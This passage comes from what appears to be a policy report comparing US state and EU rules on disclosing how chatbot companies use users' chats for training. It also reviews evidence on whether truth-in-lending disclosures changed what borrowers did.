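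Some bills go further for children. The *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* from Senator Markey's office describes a complete ban on training models with minors' personal data, even with consent.

The TLDR Act resembles a requirement that lenders state the interest rate, while a ban on advertising based on chats resembles a cap on that rate. A ban protects even people who read nothing, but it also prevents people from letting a company use their chats in return for a cheaper or better service. A consent rule keeps that choice open, though it works well only if people understand the request and the company makes refusing easy.

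### Connecticut's statement on AI training

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) amended the state's consumer privacy law, effective 1 July 2026. The amended law requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Each notice must also give the month and year of its last update.

The Connecticut Data Privacy Act applies to any business that handles the personal data of at least 35,000 consumers (down from 100,000), offers personal data for sale, or handles sensitive data, such as health information, about any number of people (Kim, 2025, *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*). A new chatbot company with a few hundred users could fall under the law as soon as some of them uploaded medical letters. The disclosure duty also applies to companies outside AI, so a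 supermarket that sold its customers' shopping records to train a language model would have to say so.

Amazon's written policies, like those of many companies in the Cybernews ranking, left the subject out. Companies covered by Connecticut's law can no longer omit it. The law also lets them use one general privacy notice instead of a separate one for Connecticut, so people in other states may benefit.

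But the law does little to make the statement noticeable. Companies must provide a conspicuous link containing the word "privacy" on their home page, on the app's download page, and in the app's settings menu or somewhere similar. The training statement can be anywhere in the notice behind that link. The statute requires the disclosure about targeted advertising to be "clear and conspicuous" but omits those words for training, although BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law*, a law firm's article, says that they apply to the training statement. Only the general duty to provide a "reasonably accessible, clear and meaningful" notice applies, so one sentence in the middle of a long document would probably be enough.

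The law does not require a company to say in that sentence whether training is the default, whether it uses chats or other data, or how to opt out. The law mentions only large language models, so a company that trained a separate image generator on users' photos might not have to disclose that.

The privacy law also contains a broad exemption for internal research to "develop, improve or repair products, services or technology." A company might argue that training a model is such research. That argument could weaken other limits on how the company uses data, but it probably would not remove the duty to disclose. The exemption protects a company's ability to collect, use and retain data, and publishing a sentence about training does not restrict any of those. A court could read the text differently.

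The same act has a rule on changes that may be more useful to existing users than the training statement. A company that makes a retroactive material change to its privacy notice or practices must notify affected consumers and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to any materially different use of data it already holds. The rule gives users more protection than many of the contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed, and it somewhat resembles the limits on changing a credit card's terms. However, the wording leaves it unclear what users could withdraw if a company trained on their chats by default, because they may never have given consent.

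Connecticut amended its privacy law again in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* summarises the amendments and mentions no change to the training statement, but it describes a much stricter disclosure about prices. From February 2027, online businesses that use personal data to raise a customer's price will, with some exceptions, have to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" in a statement readily visible to the average consumer. The legislature has therefore required a data-use disclosure with fixed wording that people will see when deciding whether to buy, but has not done the same for AI training.

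### Connecticut's AI subscription notice

Connecticut's second rule is closer to truth-in-lending law in its timing. Before starting, renewing or charging for a covered AI subscription, a company must give the consumer written notice of the key terms and get written acceptance. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) says this appears to be the first state law aimed at AI subscriptions.

Connecticut's legislature passed the rule twice. Section 1 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), enacted as Public Act 26-15, applied to any business that offered any AI technology by subscription. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026. Six days later he signed the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a long bill that also dealt with cannabis and fire inspections (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). Section 46 of that act contains a narrower version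 of the rule.

Connecticut's second act repeals and replaces the first version of the rule, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research explains in *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The narrower replacement took effect on 1 October 2026. Some legal guides can mislead readers about which version applies. Davis Polk describes the first, and Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) lists both as if they were in force together.

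The law covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than one million monthly users and sell it to the public for personal use. It does not cover people who subscribe for work. Its definition of generative AI mentions technology that generates "images, audio or video" but oddly omits text, even though the law will mostly affect chatbots. Text-only chatbots may still be covered, because the definition also includes systems that use natural language processing. Many large chatbots can also produce pictures or speech.

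For a new subscription, the notice must state any limits on the service, such as how many images a customer can generate, and whether the company can reduce or remove features at its own discretion. At renewal, the company must list any such limits or powers that are new or have changed. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) points out that the law does not specify the screen, the wording of the button or the process. Companies could therefore comply with notices that look very different from one another.

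Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce the rule, so a customer who never received the notice could not sue over it the way the Harlem shopper sued over his missing APR. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the penalty is up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. By Wiggin and Dana's count, the state's 2026 legislative session raised the number of consumer protection provisions enforced this way from four to twelve, and seven of the eight new ones concern technology companies or AI.

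None of the items the law lists concerns what the company does with chats. Two broad phrases might still cover data use, but neither the statute nor the official analysis settles whether they do.

The first phrase, "material information," could cover data use. A notice for a new subscription must contain enough material information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy, and under the law the listed items are not the only ones that count. A novelist might care far more about whether a company will train on his manuscript than about a monthly limit on images. But both listed items concern how much service the customer gets, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples next to it. The notice must also cover the key terms "of the subscription", while data-use terms often apply to free and paying users alike. In addition, the legislature had dealt with AI training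 separately, in the privacy law, only a year before.

The narrower reading seems more likely for most services. The wider one is strongest where a customer's plan affects what happens to his data, as it did with Luma's licences over users' material and with the ads that OpenAI tested on ChatGPT's Go plan. Data use is then part of what the customer is paying for, and a reasonable consumer would presumably want to know about it. Even then, the rule would do little for existing customers, because renewal notices are not required to include "material information". A company that changed its training default mid-year might not have to mention it when the subscription renewed.

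The act's definition of a subscription could extend the rule to free accounts. It covers an agreement to provide the AI system in exchange for "a fee, remuneration or compensation of any kind." Someone who pays nothing still gives the company chats that it can use to improve its models, and those chats might count as compensation. Connecticut's privacy law already defines a sale of data to include an exchange for money or "other valuable consideration."

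That comparison also weakens the argument, because it suggests that the legislature names non-monetary compensation explicitly when it means to include it. The rest of section 46 refers to purchasing and renewing, which fits a paid plan better than a free account. If chats counted as compensation, nearly every free account on a large AI service in the state would become a subscription, and a company could not collect even a first message from a free user until the user had accepted a written notice. That would be a drastic result to draw from four words, especially in a section that the legislature had just rewritten to cover fewer companies. The rule therefore probably does not cover free accounts.

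## How does EU law deal with the same problem?

EU consumer contract law can cover free chatbot accounts as well as paid ones, a point that Connecticut's subscription rule leaves in doubt. Someone in the EU who gives a company personal data instead of money for an online service is normally a consumer with contract rights. A separate data protection law covers people in the EU who use a chatbot that a company offers there, even if the company is in California or China. Both sets of rules require disclosure, but they also limit what the company may do and which contract terms bind the user. These limits protect even users who read none of the disclosures. Neither set of rules requires a standard data-use summary.

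### What the GDPR makes companies disclose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from a person, such as the text of a chat, must tell them at that point what it will do with the data, its legal ground for doing so, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. It must also list the user's rights, including the rights to see the data, have it deleted and object to its use. If the company later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell the user before doing so, which rules out the quiet, retroactive change that the FTC warned about in 2024.

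Article 14 covers data about people who are not in the conversation. If the hospital letter names a surgeon, the company holds personal data about him and must generally inform him within a month. An exception applies where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Chatbot companies cannot practically write to everyone their users mention, so they presumably rely on the exception and publish the required information instead, which the surgeon will see only if he looks for it.

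The GDPR requires the information companies give people about data use to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", but it doesn't prescribe the order, wording or length. Privacy policies generally grew longer after it took effect. European regulators advise companies to put the main points in a short first layer with links to the rest, but each company still decides what goes in that layer.

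The EU came close to requiring a standard format. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a version of the GDPR with a compulsory table of six icons showing, for example, whether a company sold personal data or kept it longer than necessary. The final law dropped the table. Article 12(7) instead lets companies add standard icons to their notices, and Article 12(8) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, design the system, but the Commission has not issued any icons. It could therefore start work on a rough equivalent of the data-use summary without a new law, although companies would not have to use it.

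EU law does guarantee prominence for one fact, the user's right to object. A company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use data must draw the user's attention to this right by the time it first communicates with them, and must present it "clearly and separately from any other information". This resembles the box in Regulation Z, but with a single item.

The table compares what a chatbot user might want to know with the GDPR's requirements.

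| What a user might want to know | What the company must disclose | What it must do in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it trains on chats | The purpose and the legal ground | Have a valid ground, plus a further exception for health data |
| Retention period | The period, or how the company sets it | Delete data it no longer needs |
| Human review | Who receives the data, including contractors; reading by staff is not a listed item | Bind contractors to its instructions and to confidentiality |
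| How to refuse | The right to object, apart from other information | Stop, unless it can show compelling reasons |
| New uses | The new purpose, before it starts | Check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or find another legal basis such as consent |

The middle column covers more of the important facts than the TLDR Act's list does, notably retention and contractors.

### When a company may train on chats

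A company that has disclosed everything may still have no right to train on users' chats. The GDPR prohibits any use of personal data without one of six legal grounds, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of these grounds could conceivably cover training on chats.

Consent requires a clear positive act. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not consent, and a training setting that is on by default almost certainly isn't either. The contract ground covers only what the company needs to do to supply the service. Since people who opt out of training still get answers, a company would struggle to show that training is necessary.

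That leaves legitimate interests, the ground that fits an opt-out. A company must first identify a lawful interest, and improving a product can be one. It must then show that it needs this data for that purpose and could not reasonably use less intrusive means. Finally, it must weigh its interest against those of its users, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treated an unconditional opt-out offered from the outset as a safeguard that can help a company at this last step.

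The outcome of this weighing is unsettled for chats. In urgent proceedings in May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Training on private chats is harder to justify on that basis, because someone who asks a chatbot about a biopsy result is not publishing anything.

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company that trains on health data needs more than a legitimate interest. It also needs explicit consent or another listed exception, and none of the other exceptions fits ordinary commercial training very well. A company that trains on every chat by default will also train on any hospital letters in those chats unless it filters them out, so health data is probably the weakest point in the companies' legal position.

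Article 21 gives users a limited right to object. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. The right is absolute only for direct marketing. Chatbot companies offer more than the text of the law requires here, because users can switch off training in the settings without giving a reason, though they still have to find the switch.

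### Consumer law and payment in data

Most EU consumer law takes the form of directives, which national parliaments write into their own law. The Consumer Rights Directive is the closest to truth-in-lending law in when it requires disclosure. Immediately before a consumer places an online order that obliges them to pay, the company must clearly and prominently show the main characteristics of the service, the total price and the length of the commitment. The order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If it is labelled only "Continue", the contract does not bind the consumer, who does not need a regulator to act or a loss to be proved.

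Since 2022 the directive has also covered people who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal duties. A chatbot company that trains on users' data falls outside that exception, so it must give free users the general pre-contract information too. But the button rule applies only when the user must pay, and even then data use is not among the items that must appear next to the button. EU law therefore requires a prominent warning about a €20 monthly fee just before a subscriber orders, but no equivalent warning about how the company will use his chats.

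The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly fills the gap. It bans misleading omissions, which means leaving out, hiding or delaying information that the average consumer needs, where this is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook under the national version of these rules for emphasising at sign-up that the service was free without adequately explaining that it used people's data commercially. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that part of the case in 2021. Anyone bringing a similar case against a chatbot company would have to show that a prominent notice about training would have changed the average user's decision. The company would point to the hundreds of millions of people who keep using chatbots with training switched on.

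A third directive, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, covers the contract itself. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term. Courts must raise the issue themselves once they have the necessary facts, so the rule can help users who don't know about it. But courts cannot review the main subject of the contract or the fairness of the price if the wording is plain. A company might argue that permission to train is the price of a free account. That argument would be weaker for a paying user, and weaker still if the permission appeared deep in a document that few people could follow.

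Even if a court struck out a term, a company that trains on the ground of legitimate interests could continue, because its right to use personal data does not depend on the contract. Striking out a term would matter more for the copyright licences that Newman and Sawicki surveyed, such as a perpetual licence over a novelist's manuscript.

The Digital Content Directive gives people who provide personal data instead of money many of the remedies that paying customers have. If the service does not do what such services normally do, they can demand a fix or end the contract. A company can change an ongoing service only for a valid reason stated in the contract, at no extra cost and with clear notice, unless the change is needed to keep the service working properly. If the change harms users more than slightly, they generally have 30 days to end the contract. The directive's drafters were uneasy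 about treating data like money, and they wrote in the preamble that personal data is not a commodity.

### The standard form for credit

The EU has required lenders to use a fixed disclosure form for consumer credit since 2010. The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, updates the form. Lenders must give borrowers this Standard European Consumer Credit Information form in good time before the contract binds them. Its first part, at most two pages long, contains the essentials, including the amount and length of the loan, the interest rate, the APR, the total to repay and the cost of paying late. A lender that provides the form less than a day before the contract binds the borrower must later remind the borrower of the 14-day right to withdraw.

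The EU's version of the APR compounds the monthly rate, so a lender would have to state about 11.5% for the $1,000 add-on loan, compared with 10.9% in the United States.

The directive goes well beyond disclosure. A lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, and may lend only if the assessment suggests the borrower will repay. Member states must also have measures against excessive rates, such as caps.

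The credit form also weakens one objection to a data-use summary, which is that data terms have no equivalent of the APR. Much of the form covers items that are not part of the APR, such as late-payment costs and the right to withdraw. Borrowers can compare these line by line, and chatbot users could compare retention periods the same way.

### Six AI contracts under EU law

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the contracts that six companies offer EU consumers for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025, comprising the terms and any documents the terms expressly made part of the contract. They asked the same 59 questions about each contract, covering the service, what users put in, what they get out, and the law that applies.

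In the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* project, two people coded each service independently. In 57 instances only one of them reported a piece of information, and in 29 they reported different things. This was about one discrepancy for every four questions, although the coders had practised on similar documents. The coders had 24 discrepancies for Copilot and two for Le Chat, whose terms fit on a single web page. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms discussed each disagreement with the coders until they agreed. The project's results page lists between one document, for Le Chat, and seven, for ChatGPT. Copilot's link to its terms led to a marketing page.

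The training terms for EU users were much the same as those for Americans. Five of the six contracts allowed the company to train on chats unless the user opted out. Google's contract did not mention training because Google covers it in its privacy policy, which is not part of the contract. Free and paying users got the same terms. Anthropic's contract allowed it to train on conversations that users had rated, even if they had opted out. All six companies shared data with others, but only Mistral gave a detailed list of the recipients and what they did.

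These results describe only contracts, so a practice missing from them may still occur. The study left out OpenAI's privacy policy because OpenAI's terms state that the policy is not part of the contract. The study records no use of ChatGPT data after a user opts out, but Christakis found a few months later that a rating overrides the opt-out.

The contracts gave users little in return. None clearly described the service's features or promised any level of accuracy or stability. All six made the user solely responsible for what the model produced. They promised 30 days' notice of new terms, which is better than what many of the contracts in Newman and Sawicki's larger survey offered, but they let the company change the service itself without warning.

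Pandit and colleagues argue that several of these terms may be unfair under EU law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive has an annex of suspect terms, and they match three of its entries to the contracts:

- Excluding the consumer's rights when a service performs badly. All six contracts disclaimed assurances of quality.
- Changing the service without a valid reason. All six reserved the power to change it without notice.
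- Letting the company alone decide whether the service meets the contract. Users had no stated standard by which to dispute a bad answer.

They also see an imbalance in training. The companies train on users' chats, while five of the six forbid users to train models on the answers. (DeepSeek allows it.)

The annex is only a guide, and a court would have to assess each term in context. Most of the disclaimers applied only as far as the law permits, which may keep them lawful but leave users unsure of their rights. Pandit and colleagues therefore call most of the terms "potentially" unfair. They are firmer about DeepSeek, which applied only Chinese law to its contracts. The case law supports them, since the Court of Justice held in 2016 that a choice-of-law term is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking their own country's protections do not apply. The study did not examine advertising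 or sign-up screens, so it does not show whether the companies also broke the ban on misleading omissions.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, required a disclosure campaign as part of the best-known enforcement action against a chatbot company. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month and restored it after publishing more information about training and adding a form that let people object to the use of their data.

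The Garante announced its final decision in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had failed to meet its duty to inform people, had not notified the authority of a March 2023 data breach, and had no system for checking users' ages. It fined the company €15 million.

The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, explaining how the company collected data for training and how people could object. OpenAI had to agree the content with the authority. The campaign would have reached people who had never used ChatGPT and so would not see a notice at sign-up, such as the surgeon named in the letter. An American regulator's order usually changes what a company shows its own customers, whereas this one required the company to pay for something closer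 to a public health campaign.

OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and challenged it, and the Court of Rome annulled it in March 2026. The case is therefore a poor precedent for ordering companies to run such campaigns, and it offers no evidence on whether one would work. The GDPR's limits can also take effect slowly. Three years passed between the first order and the judgment, and ChatGPT was available for all but a month of that time. OpenAI has since established its European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator is the lead authority for its current conduct.

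### The two pending reforms

In December 2026, EU lawmakers were still considering two large proposals. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other laws, and the Digital Fairness Act would rewrite part of consumer law.

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal included a new Article 88c, under which a company could rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. The member states, which share lawmaking power with the European Parliament through the Council of the EU, rejected the article in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council agreed a position that would allow training on personal data where it is in a company's legitimate interest, with a right to object, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia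 voted against the position as a whole.

The change of direction may be smaller than it looks, since the October text keeps the GDPR's existing Article 6 as the legal ground. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would also keep the current definition of personal data and let companies use sensitive data for AI training under new safeguards. For ordinary chats, the reform would mainly give firmer legal backing to the opt-out that companies already operate. It could matter more for hospital letters, because it would ease the restriction on sensitive data, the rule that default training has most trouble meeting. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *KI*, attacked a leaked draft from the Council's Irish presidency as the "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

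Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must do so before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. The current GDPR applies until the two agree.

The Digital Fairness Act is at an earlier stage. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and would keep the directive's ban on misleading omissions. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists manipulative interfaces, influencer marketing, addictive design and unfair personalisation among its new subjects, but not AI training or a standard summary of data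 use.

Two of the Digital Fairness Act's rules could still affect chatbots, going by the analysis in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A regulator could examine whether a training switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" breaks that rule. Article 12 would ban companies from targeting advertising by profiling people with health data or other sensitive categories. An EU version of the advertising that OpenAI tested in ChatGPT could not use the hospital letter to target ads, whether or not the user had read the terms. For some infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which the blog describes as short for a law that requires companies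 to redesign so many interfaces.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but doubt that it is coherent or would protect people effectively. They leave open how well it would protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

### Are EU users better informed or better protected?

EU users have a legal right to more information than Americans, but that right is of limited use to someone who does not open the privacy notice. The researchers who coded the six contracts often disagreed about what was in them. An ordinary EU user who wants to know what happens to his chats faces much the same search as an American.

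EU users sometimes get a better warning than US users. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would notify EU users, in its apps and by email, before it trained on their public posts and their questions to its AI. The notices would link to an objection form. Meta offered US users no equivalent form. The difference probably came from the EU right to object. A company that must legally let people refuse has to tell them how, whereas a US company can often comply by describing a practice that users cannot change.

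The stronger argument for the EU's approach is that some of its protections don't depend on users reading the terms. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over the previous three months. The agreement covered people who had never heard of the dispute. The rules on unfair terms and defective services also protect people who haven't read the terms, at least if they end up in court or their regulator acts for them.

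EU law has so far done little to change the default, though. Users who change no settings normally contribute their chats to training in Europe, as in the United States, and the Council's position on the Omnibus would make that default legally more secure.

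## Did truth-in-lending disclosure change what borrowers do?

US lenders have had to state an APR since July 1969, so researchers have more than half a century of evidence on a standard, prominent disclosure. Many more borrowers came to know their rate, and later tests showed that better forms can help people understand their loans. Researchers have had more trouble finding effects on how much people borrow or what they pay, and most measured effects are small.

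### Awareness of the APR

The share of credit card holders who were aware of their card's APR rose from 27% before the law took effect to 63% fifteen months after. *Consumers and Credit Disclosures* (Durkin, 2002) reports that the share was 71% in 1977 and between 85% and 91% in 2000, depending on how broadly awareness is defined.

Interviewers could not check people's card agreements, so they always counted people as aware if they named a rate within the range that lenders commonly charged at the time. Someone who paid 18% and guessed 15% might well have counted as aware. Durkin also points out that people may have learned about rates from better education, more use of credit, or advertising. Still, a jump in awareness of 36 percentage points in little over a year is hard to explain without the law.

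Awareness was lower for other kinds of credit. The Federal Reserve's *Annual Report to Congress on Truth in Lending for the Year 1978* (1979) draws on a 1977 survey of 2,563 people, in which 54.5% knew the APR on a recent loan with a fixed repayment schedule, up 16 points from 1970. Over three-quarters of respondents named the rate as an important credit term, far more than named the size of the payments, which had traditionally come first.

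Knowing the rate did not lead many people to compare credit terms. In 1977, 26% of households with instalment debt said they had looked for information about credit terms elsewhere. In 2001, 25% of people who had recently opened a card account said the same. The share was higher in the 1990s, and the 2001 figure comes from a small sample and covers a different product, but the figures show no sign of a steady rise.

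Borrowers gave mixed accounts of whether disclosure affected them. In the 2001 survey, 18% of cardholders said the truth-in-lending statement had affected their decision to use credit cards, and 77% said it had not. *Credit Card Disclosures, Solicitations, and Privacy Notices* (Durkin 2006) reports that when interviewers asked a different question, 27% said the APR had affected how they used their cards. The figure was 17% among people who almost always paid in full and 42% among those who owed $4,500 or more. This pattern makes sense, since someone who never carries a balance pays no interest.

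These answers probably make the disclosures look better than they are. About half of cardholders in 2001 said they read their truth-in-lending statement carefully, but in earlier surveys only about three in ten thought most people did. Durkin suspects that some respondents gave the answer they thought was correct.

### Understanding the forms

A borrower can know the APR and still misunderstand the loan. FTC researchers Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers in depth and then tested more than 800 on the disclosure forms in use at the time and on a prototype.

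Felix Salmon's *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (2007) gives some of the results for the existing forms. Nearly nine in ten borrowers could not identify the amount of upfront charges. Two-thirds did not know they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years. Four in five had trouble understanding why the APR differed from the loan's interest rate, almost 40 years after Congress made the APR central to the law.

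The prototype put the main costs and likely traps on one form. With it, the average share of correct answers rose from 61% to 80%, and the gain was largest for complex loans, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Study on Mortgage Disclosures*. The CFPB later ran a similar test of the combined mortgage forms it introduced in 2015. The more than 800 participants answered about 29% more questions correctly with the new forms than with the old ones.

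In both tests, researchers asked people to go through a form, so the results show that a good form can inform someone who reads it. The tests didn't measure whether tired borrowers at the end of a house purchase would read the form, or whether they would choose a different loan if they did.

The 2015 forms also made banks less likely to approve the mortgage applications that the rule covered, an effect that reading tests would not reveal. This was apparently partly because those loans became harder to sell to investors. Online lenders met some of the demand.

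Credit card disclosures confuse many people even in their modern format. Public Citizen's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren’t enough* describes a survey that tested how well people understood card disclosures on smartphones and other computers. More than half got less than 65% of the answers right, and only seven people got them all right.

### What happened when enforcement weakened

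The original law is hard to evaluate because it applied to every lender from the same day, so researchers have no group of similar borrowers who went without it. Card rates, competition and the number of people with cards also changed in the following decades for other reasons. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia argued in a paper on card pricing that awareness of the APR "inevitably affected price competition", since people could easily find new offers and switch. That is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

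Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes*, found a partial way around the problem. They started from people's tendency to underestimate a loan's rate when they work it out from the payments. In a 2007 draft, they reported that most people underestimate it substantially. For example, someone who sees only the monthly payments on the $1,000 add-on loan may think its rate is 6% instead of 10.9%. A lender that can hide the rate and advertise "low monthly payments" can therefore charge more to the people who make the biggest mistakes.

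In 1981 a regulatory change weakened truth-in-lending enforcement for finance companies relative to banks. Stango and Zinman compared borrowers who underestimated interest rates more with those who underestimated them less, at both kinds of lender, before and after the change. Comparing finance companies with banks controls for anything that affected both equally, such as the very high interest rates of the early 1980s, and comparing the two groups of borrowers controls for anything that made finance companies more expensive for everyone.

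According to the summary in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017), people who underestimated rates became more likely to pay more at finance companies than at banks after enforcement weakened. Disclosure had no effect on average rates, but it lowered rates for the people most likely to misjudge them.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of the original law, and it suggests that a disclosure can be worth having even if it doesn't change the average price. But people who misjudge interest may also differ from other borrowers in ways that affected what they paid after 1981, such as how far they were willing to travel for a loan. The study also covers a loosening of enforcement after borrowers had already seen APRs for over a decade, so it may understate or overstate the effect of introducing disclosure in 1969.

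Enforcement was far from perfect even for banks. The Federal Reserve estimated in its 1978 report that 85% of the state-chartered banks it supervised were not fully complying with Regulation Z, although most of the violations were technical.

### Payday loans in dollars

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers cannot repay it then, so they pay the fee and renew. A typical fee of $15 per $100 for two weeks works out to an APR of about 390%, but a borrower who thinks only about the next two weeks sees a $45 charge on a $300 loan.

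Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, tried to widen that view. According to J-PAL's summary, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, the experiment covered 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores of a national payday chain. Staff handed over the cash in envelopes, some with a short message printed on the outside. One message compared the $270 in fees on a $300 loan over three months with the $15 that a credit card at 20% would have cost. Another compared APRs, and a third described how long borrowers typically take to repay.

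The dollar message reduced borrowing the most. Bertrand and Morse report that it cut the take-up of payday loans by 11% over the next four months. According to J-PAL, it reduced the amount borrowed by $55 per pay cycle, or 23%, compared with $38 for the APR message and $28 for the repayment message.

Seira and colleagues, however, say that showing the APR had no effect on later borrowing. The two accounts may be compatible, because J-PAL gives the amount borrowed, while Seira and colleagues focus on the likelihood of borrowing at all, which the dollar message cut by 5.4 percentage points. A $38 difference could also be partly chance, since the 1,441 people were divided among several groups. Either way, showing dollars worked at least as well as showing the official rate, which is roughly what lenders had argued in the 1960s for their own reasons.

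An 11% reduction leaves most of the borrowing in place. Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether better disclosure is a sufficient remedy for payday lending, but they note that printing an envelope is cheap. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) raises the more serious caveat that the experiment held the lender's behaviour constant. The chain had agreed to take part, whereas a lender required by law to print the same message could redesign the envelope, have its staff talk over it, or change the fee structure to make the comparison look better.

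### Mexican credit cards

The largest experiment on APR-style disclosure found almost no effect. Mexico's banking regulator was considering whether to make banks send customers personalised warnings, and it paired Seira and colleagues with a large bank. They sampled 167,190 cards held by the riskiest third of the bank's customers. In February 2011 the bank sent about 77,000 of these customers one of seven messages, chosen at random, and sent the rest nothing.

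The customers paid an average of 44% a year in interest, but only 3% claimed to know their exact rate. The average customer could probably have saved about 1,800 pesos a year at the cheapest of the five largest banks. Monthly income in the sample was around 8,600 pesos.

One message stated the customer's own interest rate in very large type and came alone in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement. The 12,900 people in this group owed an average of 35 pesos less than the comparison group a month later, and 14 pesos more the month after that, on an average debt of about 17,400 pesos. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error make a fall in debt of more than 1% unlikely. The message also didn't change how many people paid late or closed their accounts.

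Another message showed people how many months they would need to clear their debt if they made only the minimum payment. A later survey found that customers expected this to take 13 months on average, when the true figure was 27. The message did not reduce debt, and it slightly increased late payment among people with high debts, perhaps because it discouraged them.

Messages that did not mention price worked a little better. The bank sent some customers a picture of a thermometer showing that their risk of default was high compared with similar people, and late payment in that group fell by about 8%. But low-risk customers who received a similar picture congratulating them began to pay late more often. Almost all of these effects disappeared within two months.

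A follow-up at two other banks tested whether customers would respond to more information than one letter about one bank's rate. Customers received a table comparing the rates and fees of competing cards, either once or every month for seven months, with about 30,000 people in each group. Neither version had a detectable effect on debt or late payment. Seira and colleagues also studied a rule that made banks print their own price ranking on statements, and again found no effect, although that was not a randomised test.

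One result suggests why the letters failed. Among customers who already had a card from another bank, and so could move their spending without applying for a new one, the interest-rate message cut debt on the first card by 525 pesos, or about 3%. The researchers checked many subgroups, so this result calls for some caution.

All of these customers had already borrowed, which might make them hard to influence. In Brazil, however, Bruno Ferman randomly varied whether offers of a fixed repayment plan for credit card debt disclosed the interest rate, so customers who were shown the rate saw it while deciding whether to accept. Seira and colleagues report that the effects on take-up were small there too.

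### Fee limits and disclosure under the CARD Act

Congress used both disclosure and direct limits in the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 (CARD Act), so their effects can be compared in the same market at the same time. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared them using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so the study used the business cards as a comparison group. Fees and interest on the two kinds of card had moved in parallel before the Act.

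From February 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the cardholder had opted in. From August, they generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 for a repeat within six months. As *Removing the Fine Print* (2023) points out, this kind of rule prevents surprise fees by stopping firms from charging them.

Each monthly statement had to show how long the customer would take to pay off the balance by making only minimum payments, and the total cost of doing so. Next to this, it had to show the monthly payment that would pay off the balance in 36 months. Customers therefore saw dollar figures for their own debt and a suggested action.

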